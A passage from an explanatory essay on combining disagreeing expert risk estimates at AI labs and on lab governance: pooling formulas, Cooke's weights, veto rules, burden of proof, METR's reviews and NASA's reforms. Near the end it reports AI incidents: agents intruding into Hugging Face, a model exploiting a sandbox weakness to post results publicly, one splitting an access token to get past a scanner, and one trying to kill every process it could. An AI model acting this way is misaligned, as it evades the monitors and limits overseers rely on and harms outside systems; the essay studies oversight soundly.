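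The lab could take its prior from the rate of break-ins in earlier tests, or ask each group what probability it would have given before seeing its own evidence. If the groups' priors differ, the lab should compare how much the evidence changed each group's odds. Suppose the security staff started at 5% and the ML engineers at 0.1%. The security staff's evidence multiplied their odds by 4.75, and the ML engineers' by about 10. The ML engineers then have stronger evidence of risk, even though their estimate is lower. Applying both multipliers to a compromise prior of 1% would give about 33%.

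### When averaging dilutes news and when multiplying counts it twice

When a lab averages estimates, it treats people who have learned nothing as though they had evidence of safety. Suppose eight people estimate a risk at 1%, then one of them reads the logs and moves to 20%. The average is now 3.4%, and adding more uninformed people would lower it further. The lab should use 20% instead if the person who read the logs interpreted them correctly and the other seven have no evidence of their own.

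Multiplying the odds overstates the risk when both groups rely on the same evidence. If both start at 1% and independently reach 20%, the combined odds are 0.25 × 0.25 × 99, or about 6.2, which is a probability of 86%. But if both reached 20% by reading the same alert, the probability is still 20%, because multiplying would count the alert twice.

In most cases at a lab, the two groups probably share some of their evidence but not all of it. The lab can then multiply their odds and divide by the odds based on the shared evidence, instead of by the original prior odds. Suppose an alert that both groups read justifies raising the probability from 1% to 5%, and each group then gets from 5% to 20% using separate evidence. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, and 5% is odds of 1/19, so the combined odds are 0.25 × 0.25 × 19, or about 1.2, which is a probability of 54%. To use this method, the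 lab needs to know what evidence each group has seen, and it can get this from the list of facts described earlier.

No formula that uses only the teams' probabilities can detect a risk that becomes apparent only when their facts are combined. One team might know that agents can write to a shared service, and another that the service has an unrepaired flaw. Each fact alone could leave an estimate at 1%, but anyone who knew both would be alarmed. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) use a similar case in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* to show that no formula can guarantee any improvement over the prior unless there are limits on how the experts' evidence can interact.

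### Pushing the average further

Forecasters sometimes push an average probability closer to 0 or 1, which they call extremizing. They usually do this by multiplying the average log-odds by a factor above 1. Tammet and colleagues cite two studies in which this improved scores in forecasting tournaments.

One justification is that people hedge. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, describes a model that was asked whether a swimming record would survive for about another month. The model calculated that the record had a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week, then lowered its answer from 98% to 97% to allow for unknown risks. If a panel hedges the same way on every question, a lab can estimate the right correction from the panel's past answers.

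Extremizing can also correct for evidence being spread across different people. Each person's estimate allows for what they don't know, but the group knows more than any one member, so its estimate should be more extreme than the average. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) shows that the size of the adjustment depends on how much the members' information overlaps. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) adds that the average forecast of a team that works closely together needs little extremizing, while forecasts from widely different sources need a lot. A lab that has just put everyone's facts on one list should therefore extremize less than one that has collected private estimates from separate departments.

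The direction of the adjustment also matters. The usual method pushes estimates away from 50%, so doubling the log-odds of 4.8% lowers it to 0.25%. If the prior was 1%, that is the wrong direction, because the evidence had already raised the pooled estimate above the prior. Neyman and Roughgarden instead push the average away from the prior. Doubling the distance between the 1% prior and the 10.5% average gives 20%, which matches the answer from Bayes' rule.

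Their main results assume that further evidence has diminishing returns, in a sense they define. They compare a formula with someone who knows all the experts' evidence, and calculate the share of that person's improvement over the prior that the formula is guaranteed to achieve. For two experts, trusting one at random guarantees 50%, averaging guarantees 71%, and extremizing from a known prior guarantees 76%. Without the prior, no formula can guarantee more than 71%. So the plain average is a sensible default if a lab has only the numbers 20% and 1% and no idea what the groups know.

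### Cooke's performance weights

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the "Classical Model", which gives more weight to experts who have shown that they judge uncertainty well. Engineers and scientists have used it on subjects such as nuclear safety, volcanoes and melting ice sheets. Experts first answer seed questions, whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn. The organisers then average the experts' estimates, weighting each expert by their answers to the seed questions.

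*Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* sets out the calculations. For each seed quantity, a person gives three values: one that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in interval i, pᵢ is the share that should have, and N is the number of seed questions, the person's deviation is

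2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ),

where an empty interval contributes zero. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would deviate at least this much by chance, using a standard approximation (a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom). With ten seed questions, a perfectly calibrated person should expect about one true answer to fall outside their 90% range. The table shows how quickly the score falls, assuming that the answers fall evenly on both sides.

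| True answers outside the person's 90% range | Calibration score |
| --- | --- |
| 2 of 10 | 0.83 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.002 |

A person could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also measures information, meaning how concentrated the person's answers are. The organisers take a range that covers everyone's answers and the truth, and extend it slightly at both ends. If rᵢ is the fraction of that range that interval i covers, the information score is the average over the seed questions of Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ). Doubling the score corresponds roughly to halving the width of a person's 90% range.

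A person's weight, before the organisers scale the weights to add up to 1, is

weight = calibration × information if calibration is at least α, and 0 otherwise.

The cut-off α is there so that people get the best long-run expected score by stating their true beliefs. The theory doesn't determine how high it should be, so the organisers try different values, score each resulting pool on the seed questions as though it were another expert, and keep the value that gives the highest product of calibration and information.

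Suppose a security engineer scores 0.83 for calibration and 0.6 for information, while an ML engineer gives narrower ranges and scores 0.10 for calibration and 1.2 for information. Without a cut-off, the security engineer's weight is 0.498 out of a total of 0.618, or 81%, and the pooled estimate is 16%. If their scores were swapped, the pooled estimate would be 4.7%. With a calibration cut-off above 0.10, the person with the lower calibration score has no influence.

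In practice the cut-off often leaves one or two people with nearly all the weight. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reanalysed a study of political violence in which the method gave one of 15 experts 98% of the weight, even though all 15 had calibration scores below 0.001. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* argues that this weighting does not reject the other experts, because a smaller group already captures their input. That would not be true at a lab where the one remaining expert was an ML engineer who said 1%, because the result would leave out the security staff's 20%.

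### Whether performance weights beat equal weights

In early comparisons, performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But these comparisons were biased toward performance weights because, as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out, they judged success with the same seed questions and formula used to set the weights. A fair test needs questions that were not used to set the weights.

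Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how well the method performs on questions that weren't used to set the weights, and whether it gives experts a reason to report each belief honestly. To test the first, Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance.

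Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, replied that removing a seed question shifts weight towards people who had answered it badly, since their mistake no longer counts against them. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, illustrate this with a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert gives heads 80% and the other 20%. A simple weighting by past success gives them equal weight, so the pooled probability of heads is 50%. If someone removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the pooled probability of tails for the removed toss is only 32%. Removing a head has the same effect on the probability of heads.

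The objection is sound, and Cooke and his colleagues have since run tests that avoid most of the problem by removing several questions at once. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended Colson and Cooke's test to 49 studies, including the original 33.

| Test | Questions held back | Wins for performance weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
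| Clemen | One at a time | 9 of 14 studies |
| Cooke | Half | 20 of 26 comparisons (13 studies) |
| Colson and Cooke | About 20% | 26 of 33 studies |
| Cooke and colleagues | About 20% | 42 of 49 studies |

Chance would almost never produce 42 wins out of 49, but a "win" here means a higher product of calibration and information, which is Cooke's own measure. On the held-out questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5. Performance weights won because their answers were more concentrated. That helps if a lab needs a narrower range, but not much if its main worry is false confidence.

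The gain in the accuracy of best guesses is also modest. Cooke and colleagues report that performance weights came 65% closer to the truth than averaging everyone's middle estimates, and that combining everyone's full distributions with equal weights came 46% closer. Performance weights were therefore only about 13% better than equal weights on full distributions (1.65/1.46), and the comparison used the same questions that were used to set the weights.

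Members of the same panel do seem to differ in skill. Cooke and colleagues shuffled answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times to see how much their scores would vary by luck. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than that of 95% of the shuffled panels. Luck alone would produce this result in two or three studies. The researchers estimate that luck could explain the differences in scores in about one panel in five.

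Clemen's question about honesty remains partly open. The method rewards honest answers over a whole set of questions in the long run, but a person can't be sure that honesty is the best policy on each one. Cooke defends judging whole sets with an example of two weather forecasters. The first is perfectly calibrated over 1,000 days. The second gives the same spread of probabilities, but it never rains when they say less than 50% and always rains when they say more. The second forecaster is badly calibrated but gets the better Brier score, at 0.08 against 0.17. Cooke uses this to show that rewarding individual forecasts is a different goal from finding calibrated experts. But a lab deciding which tests to stop would be better off with someone like the second forecaster, because it needs to tell dangerous tests from safe ones.

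Clemen (1989) reviewed the research in *Combining forecasts* and concluded that simple combinations often work reasonably well compared with complex ones. Calleo's simulations suggest a compromise, which is to weight experts without a cut-off. This reduced errors on new questions by roughly 13 to 19% compared with equal weights, while weights with the optimised cut-off gained little or nothing. The result is a reason for labs to avoid strict cut-offs, but because the experts were artificial, it doesn't predict how much a lab would gain.

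### Seed questions that a lab can settle within weeks

All of these methods depend on questions with known answers, and there are none for catastrophes. A lab could check the 20% and 1% estimates fairly soon. A break-in during the next test would be 20 times as likely under the security staff's estimate, and 15 similar tests without one would favour the ML engineers' estimate by more than 20 to 1. But if the two groups disagreed about whether the yearly probability of a catastrophe was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, it would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1.

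The lab can still score people on related events. Its red team, the people it authorises to attack its own systems, produces results every few weeks. Before the next exercise, everyone on the panel could give 5%, 50% and 95% values for questions such as these:

- How many hours will the red team need to get out of the sandbox?
- In how many of the next 500 agent runs will the agent try to reach a blocked address?
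- How many minutes will on-call staff take to respond to a planted alarm?
- How many of the 50 hardest tasks in a new hacking test will the model solve?
- How many of next month's security alerts will turn out to be real?

The list should include questions from both professions' work. If every question is about intrusions, security staff will probably score better because they know the subject, and the lab will learn little about who judges uncertainty better on other subjects. Cooke and colleagues found that about three-quarters of 530 experts failed a standard test of calibration, so a lab should expect many low scores in both professions.

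The questions should also be as unrelated as possible. If a new model turns out to be much more capable than anyone expected, it may escape faster, solve more tasks and set off more alerts, and that one surprise will make everybody look badly calibrated. Calleo estimates that in three studies with related seed questions, 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In simulations with strongly related questions, Cooke's score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, instead of the intended 5%. Ten questions about one red-team exercise could be worth only a few independent ones, so spreading them over several systems and months would help.

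Experts who score well on seed questions may still judge catastrophes poorly, because nobody gets regular feedback on catastrophes. Seed questions also have to concern fairly common events, so they don't test whether someone can distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000. A red team of five people working for a week may be a poor model for a thousand agents that share notes. The cross-validation studies don't settle whether good scores carry over, because they use scores on some seed questions to predict performance on others, and almost never on the questions that the experts were hired to answer.

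Seed questions are most useful for estimating the parts of a risk that resemble them. A good record of estimating escape times is a reason to trust someone's estimate of how well the sandbox will hold during the next test, but a much weaker reason to trust their estimate of what a more capable model will do next year. Equal weights are safer for estimates about the future model, because the lab has no record to justify unequal ones.

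### When to report the split

A pooled estimate of 10.5% could mean that everyone said about 10.5%, or that half said 20% and half said 1%. The two cases call for different actions. Attacking the sandbox for a week, as suggested earlier, might show which group is right if they are split, but it would probably teach them less if everyone agrees on how strong the sandbox is.

The single number also misleads when the lab uses it in further calculations. Suppose it plans ten similar tests. With a 10.5% risk in each, independently, the chance of at least one break-in is 67%. But if the risk is either 20% every time or 1% every time, with even odds, the chance is

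½ × (1 − 0.80¹⁰) + ½ × (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 49%.

If everyone has good grounds for 10.5%, one quiet test should hardly change their estimate. But if the two groups disagree, a quiet test is slight evidence that the ML engineers are right, so the pooled estimate falls to 9.5%, just below the lab's limit of 10%. A manager who saw only the pooled number would think the risk had become acceptable, even though the lab had learned very little about which group is right.

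In their models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues ran each expert's estimates through the model separately and combined the results only at the end, so the final distribution still reflected the experts' disagreement. They published detailed figures partly so that other experts could pinpoint where they disagree. A lab could record its own disagreements on a single page that lists each group's estimate, the result of the formula the lab chose in advance, and the stage of the event on which the groups differ most.

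A single number does little harm when the estimates are close together, or when every plausible formula gives a result on the same side of the limit. If the security staff had said 4% and the ML engineers 2%, both pools would give about 3%. The lab should still check whether the two groups have separate evidence. If they did, and both had started at 0.5%, Bayes' rule would give about 14%.

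## How labs decide when their experts still disagree

A lab can collect estimates carefully, let people compare their evidence, and still end up with security staff at 20% and ML engineers at 1%. Someone then has to decide whether the test goes ahead. Often the right decision is the same whichever group is correct.

### When the lab needn't settle the dispute

Suppose that going ahead has a probability p of causing a harm H, and that stopping would prevent the harm at a cost C. The lab should stop when the expected harm exceeds the cost of stopping:

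p × H > C, or p > C/H.

If the harm would be 1,000 times as bad as the delay, the threshold is 0.1%. Estimates of 1% and 20% are both far above it, so the lab should stop. If the harm would be only twice as bad as the delay, the threshold is 50%, and the lab should go ahead on either estimate. The dispute affects the decision only when the harm would be between 5 and 100 times as bad as the delay. A lab that forbids tests with more than a 10% chance of a break-in is treating a break-in as ten times as bad as a delay. Its threshold lies between the two estimates, so its choice of pooling formula could determine whether the test goes ahead.

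A lab can use the same arithmetic to work out how much to pay to find out which group is right. Suppose the harm is ten times the cost of a delay and each group is equally likely to be right. Going ahead has an expected cost of 105% of the cost of a delay, so stopping is slightly better. If the lab knew which group was right, it would stop if the risk was 20% and go ahead if it was 1%, which would reduce its average cost to 55% of the cost of a delay. It should therefore be willing to spend up to 45% of the cost of a delay on having specialists attack the sandbox. If the harm is 1,000 times the cost of a delay, the lab would stop whatever the specialists found, so their work would be worth nothing for this decision, though it might help the lab fix the sandbox.

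Stopping rarely removes a risk entirely. If a pause lowers the probability from p to q, the lab should stop when (p − q) × H > C. A week of repairs that halves the risk raises the threshold for stopping from 0.1% to 0.2%, which doesn't change the decision here. But if the lab would run the same test in the same sandbox a week later, the pause doesn't reduce the risk, however dangerous the test is. People who ask for a stop should therefore say what the lab would do during the pause.

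If a catastrophe would be a million times as bad as a delay, then under the formula even a probability of 1 in 100,000 is a reason to stop, and a lab that followed the rule literally might train very little. Labs reply that the danger would remain because their competitors would carry on, which in the formula means that q is close to p. Anthropic argues in its Responsible Scaling Policy that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the world could end up less safe.

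The argument may be correct, but every lab can make it about the others, and if they all do, none of them stops. Labs also bear the losses from their own delays, while outsiders would suffer most of the harm from going ahead. As a safeguard, Anthropic's policy requires both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, to explicitly approve the risk assessment when a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed.

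### One executive, a majority or a veto

For the cases in between, a lab needs a rule about who decides. One accountable executive can act quickly, weigh the strength of each group's evidence and answer for the result. But the executive may have a release date to meet, or may never hear about the evidence that matters, as seems to have happened with NASA's booster seals.

The result of a majority vote depends on who votes. Six ML engineers who haven't read the logs will outvote two security engineers who have. Giving each team one vote removes the larger team's advantage, but it still ignores whether a team has evidence for its view or only a hunch.

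If each team has a veto, any one of them can stop an activity. Suppose a lab has three teams, and each misses 20% of real dangers and objects to 10% of safe activities. If their errors are independent, all three miss a danger 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time, and at least one objects to a safe activity 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% of the time.

| Rule | Real dangers missed | Safe activities stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
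| One team decides | 20% | 10% |
| Two of three teams must object | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Any team can veto | 0.8% | 27.1% |

A majority vote of three teams misses fewer dangerous activities than one team does, and makes fewer needless stops. Choosing between a majority vote and a veto is harder. If 1 activity in 50 is dangerous, a lab that runs 1,000 activities will let through about two dangerous ones by majority vote. If any one team can veto an activity, the lab will let through about 0.16 but make 238 more needless stops. The veto is better if a dangerous activity does more than about 125 times as much harm as a needless stop. If only 1 activity in 1,000 is dangerous, it has to do about 2,500 times as much harm. A veto therefore makes more sense for hacking tests that run with safeguards off than for every training run.

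The 0.8% also depends on the teams making independent mistakes. Suppose that 10% of dangers are invisible to all three teams, perhaps because they all rely on the same test and the model recognises it. If each team still misses 20% overall, it misses 1 in 9 of the remaining dangers. Together they miss

0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)³ ≈ 10.1%.

The veto has lost most of its benefit. A fourth team that read the same test results would hardly help, but one that looked at different evidence might.

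Frequent false alarms can also lead staff to take alarms less seriously, which is called alarm fatigue. If 1 activity in 50 is dangerous, about 13 of every 14 stops would be needless. Suppose each team becomes reluctant to object, so that it stops 3% of safe activities but misses 40% of dangers. The veto then stops only 9% of safe activities, but it misses 6.4% of dangers, eight times as many as before.

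A lab might let an executive overrule vetoes that seem mistaken. If the executive releases 80% of the vetoed safe activities but also 10% of the vetoed dangerous ones, the lab misses 10.7% of dangerous activities and stops 5.4% of safe ones. A simple majority vote would have done better on both measures. Letting an executive overrule vetoes can therefore cancel the benefit of having them, unless the executive very rarely releases something dangerous.

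These error rates are invented, and real ones would differ between teams. A lab could roughly estimate its own teams' rates by planting faults in some proposed tests and seeing who objects.

### Who has to prove what

A burden-of-proof rule determines what a lab does when the evidence is too weak to settle the question. Suppose a lab allows at most 1 dangerous failure in 10,000 runs, and a model has completed 3,000 clean trials. The true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, so nobody has shown whether the model meets the limit. The lab goes ahead if the critics have to prove danger, but if the people who want to proceed have to prove safety, they need about 30,000 clean trials.

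NASA twice wrongly put the burden of proof on engineers who were worried about safety. Thiokol's engineers had to prove that launching Challenger was unsafe, when normally they would have had to show that it was safe. In January 2003, a piece of foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch, and engineers wanted pictures of the damage. Managers did not pursue the request, and Columbia broke up on its way home, killing all seven astronauts. The board that investigated the accident found that these engineers also had to prove that the situation was unsafe.

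Requiring proof of safety also has two problems. If nobody says how much evidence is enough, a determined critic can always ask for more. And the people who want to proceed will usually run the tests, so they can choose ones they expect to pass. A lab can reduce both problems by agreeing beforehand on the limit and the evidence required, and by letting another team choose some of the tests.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule, mentioned earlier, sets the burden of proof in emergencies. The paged teams should pause the activity unless they can conclusively show that the alarm is false. Responders can also end the experiment immediately. In August, the company was working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered the page.

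It is unclear from OpenAI's published description of the rule what happens if the security team thinks an alarm is real and the research team thinks it is false. If all the teams must agree before the activity continues, each of them has a veto. The description also doesn't define a false alarm. On 27 June, responders correctly traced suspicious scanning to a hacking test. Under the new rule, the run could still have continued if an alarm counts as false whenever a test explains it, but the responders would have had to pause it if an alarm counts as real whenever agents are reaching systems they shouldn't.

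A half-hour delay can also matter. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light, so a pause could come about an hour after the first sign. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that took an hour to find a weakness in its sandbox, then used that weakness to post its results on a public website. An automatic pause that people could lift would be safer than an automatic notification, but it would interrupt more harmless work.

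### What the labs promise

For larger decisions, OpenAI relies on its executives. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from different parts of the company, assesses models' capabilities and safeguards and makes recommendations to the leadership. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's safety and security practices. In August, OpenAI was still planning to clarify who may make decisions during incidents involving misaligned models, including who may pause an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Clarity about who may approve a restart would have mattered on 7 July, when the hacking tests resumed.

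Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months and collect comments from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do. They send their decision, the full report and the internal comments to the board and the trust. The comments let dissenting staff reach people above the executives, but normally only after the executives have decided. The policy does not require the executives to answer each objection.

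Anthropic's staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously or by name. They can choose who receives the report, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a board member can receive complaints about the officer. In 2026 Anthropic added more channels and a way to make informal inquiries. However, AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, notes that this is not a complete whistleblowing policy, because it covers only suspected breaches of the scaling policy. Disagreeing with a Risk Report is not a breach, so a security engineer who puts a risk at 20% when the report calls it "low" would have to rely on the internal comments.

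Google DeepMind leaves more to committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council review and approve the response plan when a model reaches a warning threshold for a dangerous capability. A committee can bring several professions into the decision, but can also make it harder to tell who is responsible for a mistake.

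These are mostly promises about procedure, and labs can change them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the first versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. The February 2026 version replaced that commitment with recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

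Anthropic also commissions a review about once a year to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewers don't focus on whether the decisions were good, so a lab could follow every procedure and still keep making the same mistake.

There is some evidence that one pause worked. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI gave some staff access to a model designed to work on its own for long periods. The model did things the company had not tested for. In one case, a scanner stopped it from using an access token to get other systems' private solutions, so it split the token in two and rebuilt it later. OpenAI paused internal use, wrote new tests based on these incidents, and built a monitor that follows a whole series of actions and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. The company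 then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the following weeks.

OpenAI has not published how many cases it replayed or how many the safeguards missed. It rated all the missed cases as low severity, including one in which the model tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on a machine, but the command timed out before it ran. Rating this case as low severity because nothing happened comes close to treating a near miss as a success.

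OpenAI published its account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face. The two statements are consistent, because the new safeguards applied to staff's use of the long-running model and the hacking tests ran without them. But a pause in one part of a lab does little good if another part keeps running similar models with fewer safeguards.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

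An outside evaluator can check whether a lab's experts have reached a reasonable conclusion. METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 shows how much such a check can reveal and how much control the lab keeps.

The disagreement concerned a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic counts the threshold as crossed if it sees, or expects to see, its models' capabilities improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and if that help is plausibly a substantial cause. After a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must get a full external review of any Risk Report on that model whose public version omits important information.

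Anthropic concluded in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that it had not reached this threshold, although SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) notes that the company was less confident than before. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But in the private version it added that exceeding a factor of 2 overall seemed plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

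In November, METR judged that the August report had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

The same day, METR published its own estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the METR staff involved agreed, and they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Their main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, and reasonable changes to the method gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

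The evidence is too imprecise to distinguish a rate of 1.97 from 2, so the outcome depends on where the burden of proof lies. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed when it determines that the conditions hold, so if the evidence is unclear, the threshold counts as not crossed. If the company had needed to show that the rate was below 2, its evidence in August would not have been enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as concluding that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed from current ones.

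Outsiders can't check most of this. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and now its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

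Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. The company may have had a good reason, but the check would have directly tested whether that division matched its stated priorities.

Other METR reviews had different limits. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also covered Google, Meta and OpenAI. No company could veto its publication, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its private information.

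METR says it needs good relationships with the companies, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers should not depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its reviews, but it can't do them without access. A regulator with a legal right to see the evidence would not depend on good relationships for access.

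### Staff who doubt that new models can be released

By late November, disagreement inside the labs had become public. In *AI employees sound alarm*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

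OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training. It said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and cited a delay in training a recent model to allow more security work.

Anthropic's point about internal models is strong. Keeping the most capable models inside the labs, as some people want, reduces misuse by customers but does little about an agent that breaks out on its own. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before any release. Keeping a model internal can also reduce outside scrutiny. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said that external safety tests were completed after it had deployed its model broadly inside the company.

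The Axios report is evidence that serious disagreement exists, but it doesn't show how common that disagreement is. Two dozen people are a small fraction of the staff at two large companies and may not be typical. The report also doesn't compare professions, so it can't show whether security staff were more worried than ML engineers. The staff's distrust still matters, because giving one executive the final say works badly if employees stop reporting what they see because they expect that person to ignore them.

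### NASA after Columbia

NASA changed its rules to give dissenting engineers more power. The board that investigated the loss of Columbia recommended an independent technical authority to set engineering standards, approve every exception to them, and decide what counted as an anomaly. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. Before the Challenger disaster, such an authority would have decided whether to waive the restriction on the booster seals, without having to meet a launch deadline.

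NASA now has separate authorities for engineering, safety and health, and a formal dissent process. An employee asked to accept a decision can agree, disagree but support it, or disagree and file a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and take the document to the next level of management. It can go as high as NASA's administrator. A lab could easily copy this process, since the document is much like the single page of estimates and disagreements described earlier.

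In June 2006, NASA had to decide whether to launch the shuttle Discovery even though foam could still come off its fuel tank. The chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against launching, but the administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. The two men did not appeal, because they had separated the risk to the shuttle from the risk to the crew and objected mainly to the risk to the shuttle. If foam damaged it, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station until a rescue. Discovery launched in July and returned safely.

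The safe landing doesn't show that Griffin was right, any more than the 24 flights before Challenger showed that the seals were safe. But the process had improved. The objections reached the person who made the decision, everyone knew who that was, and the objectors explained why they did not appeal.

AI labs lack some of the conditions that made NASA's reforms possible. NASA had no competitor about to launch a shuttle, and it could pay its technical authority from a budget that did not depend on launches, whereas nearly everyone at a lab benefits when the company does well. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, for example, is a co-founder who makes the final decision together with the chief executive. A safety team with its own budget and direct access to the board would be closer to NASA's model.

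### Legal protection

An employee who loses an argument inside a lab may want to tell a regulator. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who do so. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who makes one.

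This protection applies only to employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Many security staff and alignment researchers would probably qualify, but an ML engineer who builds training tools and notices something alarming might not. That engineer could still use California's general whistleblower law, but it protects people who report suspected violations of the law, and a dangerous test may not violate any law.

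The act also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The intrusion at Hugging Face was serious, but nothing published suggests that it came near either figure. An employee who had warned about that test beforehand might have had to argue that a much worse outcome was foreseeable. In the European Union, the general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but they too protect employees who report lawbreaking, not those who only disagree about a probability.
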